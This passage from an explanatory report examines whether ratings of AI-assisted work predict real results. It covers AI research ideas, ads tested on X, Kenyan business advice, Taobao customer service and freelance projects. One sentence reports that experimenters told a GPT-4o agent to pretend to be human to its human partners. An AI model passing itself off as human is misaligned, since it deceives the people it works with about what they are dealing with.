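The AI ideas led on all four measures before the research and trailed on all four afterward, losing significantly more points than the human ideas on each. None of the differences in final scores was statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. Several became significant when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but reviews of the same paper are not independent. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that they were worse than the human ones.

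Differences in execution probably don't explain the result. Reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and for how faithfully the researchers had followed the original idea. People working on AI ideas spent less time, 94 hours on average compared with 113 for the other group. This could have hurt the results, or the ideas may have needed less work. The high dropout rate adds some uncertainty, although almost everyone who left did so for personal reasons.

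The reviewers also had different information in the two rounds. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which analyzes the study's reasoning, people rating proposals often had to speculate about results, whereas people rating finished projects could examine them and applied higher standards of rigor. The human ideas' effectiveness scores barely changed between rounds, while the AI ideas lost almost two points. Higher standards alone should have lowered both groups' scores by about the same amount, so the first raters had overestimated how well the AI ideas would work more than they had overestimated the human ones.

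The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't make a method less original. Similarities to earlier work may have been easier to see in the papers. Disappointing results may also have lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything else, as the halo effect would predict. The novelty score given to a proposal can therefore change considerably even when the central idea stays the same.

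If the final scores are treated as the outcome, this is a partial test of Prentice's condition, and the condition fails. The AI ideas' overall scores were 0.79 points higher before the research but 0.56 points lower afterward. If higher-rated proposals led to better papers, the AI ideas should have kept at least some of their advantage. Within each group, early scores were also mostly only weakly related to later ones. For AI ideas, excitement scores before and after the research were moderately negatively correlated.

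This evidence applies only indirectly to P&G. Claude generated the research ideas without a professional choosing and developing them, whereas P&G's employees could reject bad suggestions and add what they knew about the company. Current models are also much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the size of the drop may be very different now. The final scores were still experts' opinions, which may not match how useful the research proves to be.

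But the studies do identify poor feasibility as a weakness to look for at P&G. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that early work found AI research ideas highly novel but often less feasible than human proposals. At P&G, AI raised the scores for novelty and quality but made no significant difference to those for feasibility. A proposal may seem exciting because it leaves out difficulties that an engineer would soon discover.

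P&G could test for this by choosing proposals at random from all four experimental conditions. Staff who did not know which proposals involved AI could build a simple prototype of each, record what proved impossible, and show the results to consumers. Even without prototypes, about 20 consumers per idea could read a description and say whether they would buy the product. The descriptions should be similar in length, because Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, found that people rate ideas higher when the descriptions use more words. The consumers' answers would approximate demand better than another quality score, but people don't always buy what they say they want.

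## Measuring market results directly: advertisements, small firms and customer service

An advertisement can reach thousands of people the day after someone writes it, while a new toothbrush may take years to reach a shop. Researchers can then compare raters' opinions of the advertisement with how many people clicked on it. Small businesses and customer service departments also produce results within days or months. Experiments in these settings measure some of the results that the P&G study had to leave out.

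### Eleven thousand advertisements

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 people made online ads for a think tank's annual report in October 2024. Each person worked with either another person or an AI agent, a model that can act in a shared workspace as well as answer questions. In January and February 2025, the researchers ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X.

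The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They were roughly representative of the US population in gender and ethnicity, and only about half had full-time jobs. Probably few of them were marketing professionals, so the first stage resembles an online laboratory experiment more than a field experiment. The second stage took place in a real advertising market.

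Each team had 40 minutes to submit as many ads as it could. Each ad had an image, a headline, a main text and a description. Teams could use one of seven stock images or generate new ones with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The agent ran on GPT-4o and could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only its human partner could submit an ad. The researchers instructed the agent to pretend to be human, but 94.5 percent of its human partners who answered a question about this afterward believed it was an AI.

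People with an AI partner submitted about 5.8 ads each, 50 percent more than the 3.9 submitted by each member of a human pair. Together, the two people in a pair submitted 7.6 ads, so one person with AI produced about three quarters as many ads as two people did.

We can't tell from these figures how much the AI added, because nobody worked alone. Two strangers may produce less together than they would separately, and both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission. The researchers also removed 83 of the human pairs' sessions (14 percent) because one partner dropped out. This exclusion affected only the human pairs, since an AI partner can't drop out. A manager might prefer to count those sessions, because absent colleagues are a drawback of working in pairs.

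In a related paper, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) disclose that they cofounded a company that sells AI personalization services and distributes Pairit, the platform they used for the experiment. They registered both stages in advance, and the click counts come from X, which limits how far this interest could have affected the main results.

### What raters thought and what people clicked

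Another 1,168 Americans, recruited through Prolific, rated the ads. They didn't need to know about marketing. People who see ads every day are a reasonable stand-in for an ad's audience. Each person rated 40 ads, scoring three statements from 1 to 7: that the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", that the image was appealing, and that they were likely to click. Each ad received about four ratings.

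For the test on X, Ju and Aral took one or two ads from each participant and placed them in 400 campaigns of five ads. Each campaign ran in its own set of ZIP codes, so campaigns did not compete for the same people. X displayed the ads 4.9 million times, which led to 7,546 clicks. The table gives the difference between ads made with an AI partner and ads made by human pairs.

| | Difference with AI | 95 percent confidence interval |
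|---|---|---|
| Text rating | +0.32 points | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Image rating | −0.14 points | −0.18 to −0.09 |
| Rated likelihood of clicking | −0.01 points | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Click-through rate | −1% | −6% to +4% |
| Cost per click | +$0.12 | −$0.30 to +$0.53 |
| Time spent viewing the report | 0% | −9% to +9% |

The click-through rate, the share of displays that lead to a click, averaged 0.14 percent, and the average cost per click was $7.53. The intervals for the ratings are probably too narrow, because they treat ads by the same team as independent. In the smaller sample that ran on X, where the researchers allowed for this, the interval for text was about 0.20 to 0.45 points.

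The ads made with AI had better text and worse images, and performed about as well on X as the ads made without it. Their texts were also more similar to each other, as measured by how far each text's embedding was from the average for its condition.

Some of the differences in text may come from blank fields. People with AI filled in the headline, main text and description 15 to 17 percentage points more often than people in human pairs. The raters' first question was whether the text was present, so a missing headline should have lowered the score. If a blank field lowered an ad's score by two points, the gap in completion alone would produce a difference of about 0.3 points. Blank fields can also make the human pairs' ads look more varied, since an ad missing half its text differs from the typical ad. Comparing only complete ads would show how much of each result remains.

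### Better text, more clicks

Among all the ads on X, each additional point in the text's rating was associated with a click-through rate about 3.5 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 6.3 percent). On the average rate of 0.14 percent, that is an increase to about 0.145 percent. People who clicked also spent about 5.5 percent longer on the report for each extra point, but this result was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers weighted every visit equally instead of every ad. Their estimates suggest that a typical visit lasted only a couple of seconds, so 5.5 percent is about a tenth of a second.

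This is some of the most direct evidence that ratings of work made with and without generative AI are related to what an audience does, but the relationship is weak. The published standard errors imply that text ratings had a standard deviation (SD) of at most about 1.4 points, so an ad rated one SD higher got at most about 5 percent more clicks. By comparison, a product idea at Quirky that consumers rated one SD higher had about 51 percent higher sales. The ads all promoted the same report, so they had less room to differ than household gadgets do. Each ad also had only about four raters, and errors in the ratings make the relationship look weaker than it is.

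The researchers also didn't randomly assign better text to some ads. People who write well may also choose images that fit the message, so their ads might have done better than others even with mediocre text. To test the effect of the text itself, researchers would have to run the same ad with better and worse versions of its text.

Even then, X's software would complicate the comparison. It shows ads to the people it expects to respond, so two ads in the same campaign may reach different audiences. If it shows one ad to students and another to retired people, their click-through rates depend on both the ad and the audience. Ju and Aral therefore describe their results as conditional on the platform's algorithms. This combined effect may be what matters to advertisers, since they face the same algorithms. But for a researcher trying to validate a rating, the click-through rate also reflects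 the software's choice of audience, which no rater could have judged.

The estimated effect of image quality on cost per click has changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version reported that each extra point of image quality significantly reduced the cost per click, by about 27 cents. In the October 2026 version, the reduction is 18 cents, which is only marginally significant (p < 0.1), and it is not significant even at that level when the researchers also control for the type of team. The later version drops 38 ads, but the estimate seems to have changed mainly because Ju and Aral chose different control variables. When they add raters' likelihood of clicking to the new model, as the earlier version did, the estimate rises to 29 cents and is significant. The abstract still lists lower costs as a benefit of better images, but a result that depends on one control variable is weak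 evidence. The estimate for text has also shrunk, from nearly 6 percent more clicks per point to 3.5 percent, but remains significant.

### How both findings can be true

AI improved the text, and better text went with more clicks, but the experiment found no increase in clicks from AI. The size of the effects explains most of this apparent contradiction. AI raised the text rating by 0.322 points in the sample on X, and each point went with about 3.5 percent more clicks, so the expected gain was about 1 percent. The experiment could not have detected a gain that small, since its interval for the total effect runs from −6 to +4 percent.

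The researchers would have needed almost 50 times as much advertising to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent gain. That would have meant around 350,000 clicks and cost well over a million dollars.

Ju and Aral offer a different explanation, that the weaker images cancelled out the benefits of the better text. Their own estimates give this little support for clicks. In logarithmic units, where 0.01 is about 1 percent, the total effect breaks down as follows:

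total effect = text gain × value of text + image loss × value of images + everything else

−0.011 ≈ 0.322 × 0.035 − 0.114 × 0.008 − 0.021

The first product is a gain of about 0.011 and the second a loss of about 0.001, so the loss from images offset less than a tenth of the gain from text. The last term, −0.021, makes the total negative. It represents any difference in clicks between the two kinds of ad when their text and image ratings are equal. For cost per click, the estimated effects of text and images roughly cancelled out, but neither was statistically significant.

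The last term must be zero for ratings to be a valid surrogate for clicks. Its confidence interval runs from about −7 to +3 percent, so the data are compatible with a valid surrogate, but also with a hidden disadvantage of AI ads several times larger than the benefit of their text. Even with almost five million displays, the experiment was too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

A 1 percent gain in clicks, if real, would give an organization that spends $100,000 on ads about $1,000 worth of extra clicks, and one that spends $100 million about $1 million worth. Few companies would care about that difference on a small campaign, and for a small advertiser the time saved in writing the ads may matter more.

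### What raters could not foresee

The raters also said how likely they were to click, which of all their ratings is the closest to a forecast of the market result. Once Ju and Aral accounted for text and image quality, this rating did not help predict clicks, costs or viewing time.

Considered on its own, the likelihood-of-clicking rating still carried some information about clicks, because it rose and fell with the other two ratings. If all three ratings varied by similar amounts, the published figures imply that an ad rated one point higher for likelihood of clicking got about 1.6 percent more clicks. That is less than half the figure for text quality and probably too small to distinguish from zero. The correlations suggest that people's answers about clicking partly reflected their opinion of the image. Those answers correlated more closely with image ratings (0.68) than with text ratings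 (0.55), whereas real clicks tracked only the text.

Asking raters to predict the outcome that matters therefore isn't always better than asking them to judge the work itself. Raters are paid to look at an ad, while someone scrolling through X may ignore it. They can easily say whether a sentence is clear, but to say whether they would click, they have to imagine coming across the ad while scrolling.

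Using a model to grade the ads would have misled the researchers more than the human ratings did. GPT-4o-mini rated every ad on the same three questions. It scored the ads made with AI higher than the others for text and likelihood of clicking, and no differently for images. The human raters scored the images in the AI ads lower and expected both kinds of ad to attract equal interest, which fits the results on X better. The intervals for clicks are too wide to prove the model wrong, but its scores did not reflect the lower quality that people noticed in the images, which another OpenAI model had often generated.

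Clicks are a noisy measure of how well a single ad performs, because the average ad received fewer than four. An ad that would earn 3.8 clicks on average will, by chance, get two or fewer more than a quarter of the time and six or more almost a fifth of the time. An advertiser who ran five ads and kept the one with the most clicks would often keep one that had done well by chance. The researchers could compare the average performance of about a thousand ads of each kind, but they could not tell which individual ads were best, so they could not test whether the more similar texts made a company's best ad worse.

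### Advice for small businesses in Kenya

The X experiment measured clicks, which bring an advertiser closer to a sale, but nobody in it sold anything. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, first circulated in 2023) measures revenue and profit. The researchers randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 business adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide.

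On average, the AI adviser had no significant effect on the businesses' performance. Businesses that were doing well at the start gained roughly 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the paper, and those that were doing badly lost about 8 to 10 percent.

If the two groups were the same size, those figures would average out to a gain of 3 to 5 percent. Small businesses' profits vary so much that an experiment of this size could easily miss a gain that small. If the logarithm of profit has a standard deviation of 1, a business one standard deviation above average earns nearly three times as much as an average one. With 320 businesses each in the treatment and control groups, AI would then have to raise profits by at least about 25 percent for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Adjusting for each business's earlier profits improves precision, but effects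 of a few percent would still be very hard to detect.

The split between stronger and weaker businesses matters for ratings of advice, because a rating gives one score to advice that is worth different amounts to different owners. A panel could score the adviser's answers for clarity and good sense, but it would not see what the owners did next. An owner has to judge which suggestions suit the business, find the money and carry them out. The same advice to lower prices may bring in new customers at one shop and remove the profit from another.

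In the 2023 BCG working paper, AI appeared to help weaker consultants most, the opposite of the pattern in Kenya. Raters scored the consultants' written answers within the experiment, whereas the Kenyan entrepreneurs had to act on advice in their own markets. A chatbot can more easily fill a gap in a written answer than give someone the judgement to reject a bad suggestion. That is a plausible explanation for the opposite results, but the studies also differ in country, occupation and experience, so comparing them cannot establish it.

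*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, is not evidence on this question. It claimed large gains in new products at a materials company, but MIT disowned it in May 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data or the research.

### Satisfied customers who came back

Customer service offers a different test because the customer who receives the work also rates it. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the workers who answer customers' messages for Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers wrote about returns, refunds, repairs and other problems with orders. A chatbot dealt with each customer first and passed those it could not help to the workers.

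Alibaba randomly gave some of these employees an assistant built on its Qwen language models. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution in a message that the employee could send, edit or ignore. Because some employees ignored the assistant, the researchers estimated both the effect of having access to it and the effect of using it.

Employees with the assistant identified problems sooner and finished conversations faster. Customers gave them higher ratings on a scale from one to five, and fewer customers were dissatisfied. But the number of customers who returned with the same problem within three days did not change significantly.

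Unlike expert raters, customers may not know the refund policy and can't compare the employee's answer with a better one. But they know how the conversation felt, which is part of what the company is selling. Customers who feel well treated may shop there again even if they had to ask twice, so the higher ratings may have commercial value of their own.

The two measures can diverge because they are taken at different times. Taobao invites customers to rate the service when the conversation ends, before a customer who was promised a refund has received the money. If the refund goes to the wrong account, the customer finds out later and the rating stays the same. Similarly, P&G raters score a plan before anyone has tried to carry it out.

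A repeat contact isn't a perfect measure either. Some customers with unsolved problems give up, and others telephone. But it costs the company money and does not depend on anyone's impression of the writing. If every contact takes the same time and has the same chance of leading to another, the time an employee spends on each problem is:

time per problem = length of a conversation ÷ (1 − chance of a repeat contact)

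In a hypothetical company where conversations last ten minutes and each has a 20 percent chance of a repeat, a problem takes 12.5 minutes on average. If the assistant shortens conversations to nine minutes and the repeat rate stays the same, the average falls to about 11.3 minutes. If repeats rise to 28 percent, it returns to 12.5 minutes. A company that measured only speed and ratings could therefore misjudge what it had gained.

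The averages also don't show that the best employees did worse with the assistant. Ni and colleagues divided employees into fifths by their customer ratings from before the experiment. Those with low ratings improved most. In the top fifth, the assistant lowered ratings, increased dissatisfaction and led to more repeat contacts within three days. These employees handled several conversations at once, and with the assistant they spent longer away from each one and replied more slowly in its later stages. More customers also wrote again within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted routines that had worked well, although the process data aren't enough to prove this.

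For the top fifth of employees, ratings and repeat contacts both got worse, so a company watching either measure would have noticed the problem. Across all employees, ratings improved but repeat contacts did not. A rating can therefore track the later result better for some groups of workers than for others in the same experiment, and a validation study of one group may not apply to another.

Customers' ratings don't always rise with productivity either. Ni and colleagues contrast their results with those of Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), who studied technical support for businesses. An AI assistant there increased the number of problems employees resolved per hour, but customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved changed little on average. Technical support conversations are longer and more complex than conversations about refunds. The same kind of software may therefore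 improve different measures in different settings, and researchers who choose only one measure in advance could miss the main benefit or problem.

### Paid projects with a known price

Unlike most office work, each freelance project has an agreed price. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. For each project, it includes the client's instructions, the work a professional delivered and the price. AI agents attempt the same projects, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's.

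The best agent at the time of release, Manus, met this standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. Much stronger systems have appeared since, so the figure is out of date, but the design remains useful. GDPval estimates a task's value from hours and average wages, whereas these projects have prices that clients actually paid. Researchers can therefore also measure success by money earned instead of projects completed. An agent that completes nine projects worth $100 each and fails at one worth $5,000 has succeeded at 90 percent of the projects but earned about 15 percent of the money.

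The test still relies on raters, because no client buys the AI's work. For example, an evaluator can accept an architectural drawing without having to build from it.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI alone, so it can't show what a freelancer gains from using AI. Researchers could adapt its method for teams by randomly giving some freelancers AI, delivering their work to real clients, and recording whether the clients accepted it, asked for revisions or hired the same person again.

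### Choosing an outcome

The measures in these studies differ in cost, in how soon they are available, and in how close they come to market value.

| Outcome | Cost | Delay | Noise | Closeness to value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | Raters' time | Days or weeks | Moderate, and falls with more raters | An opinion before anyone uses the work |
| Clicks on an ad | A few dollars per click | Days | Very high for a single ad | Real behavior, but no purchase |
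| Customer's rating | Very low | Minutes | Depends on how many customers answer | How the service felt |
| Repeat contact | Very low if the company keeps records | Days | Misses people who give up | Whether the problem seems solved |
| Acceptance of a priced project | Evaluators' time | Days or weeks | Evaluators may disagree | A real price, but a hypothetical buyer |
| Revenue or profit | Surveys or access to accounts | Months | Very high | Closest |

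Outcomes closer to economic value tend to be noisier because more things affect them. A shop's profit depends on the weather, rent and local competition as well as on the advice its owner received. In Ju and Aral's sample of roughly 2,000 ads, the effect of AI on text ratings was five times its standard error, while the effect on clicks was less than half its standard error. A study of these ads could therefore have reported a clear success or no detectable effect, depending on which outcome it recorded.

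Working conditions also matter. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of about 20 to 60 percent in controlled experiments and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. These studies cover different tasks and tools, so the gap doesn't measure how much of a laboratory gain a real company would get. But managers still have reason to expect less than the 50 percent gain Ju and Aral found in a 40-minute session where participants had no other work to do.

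For most companies, a sensible compromise is to rate all the work and test a random sample of it in the market. Ju and Aral collected ratings for all 11,024 ads and paid to run only 2,000. They drew the 2,000 from ten bands of predicted clicks, from lowest to highest, so the test included ads that raters expected to fail.
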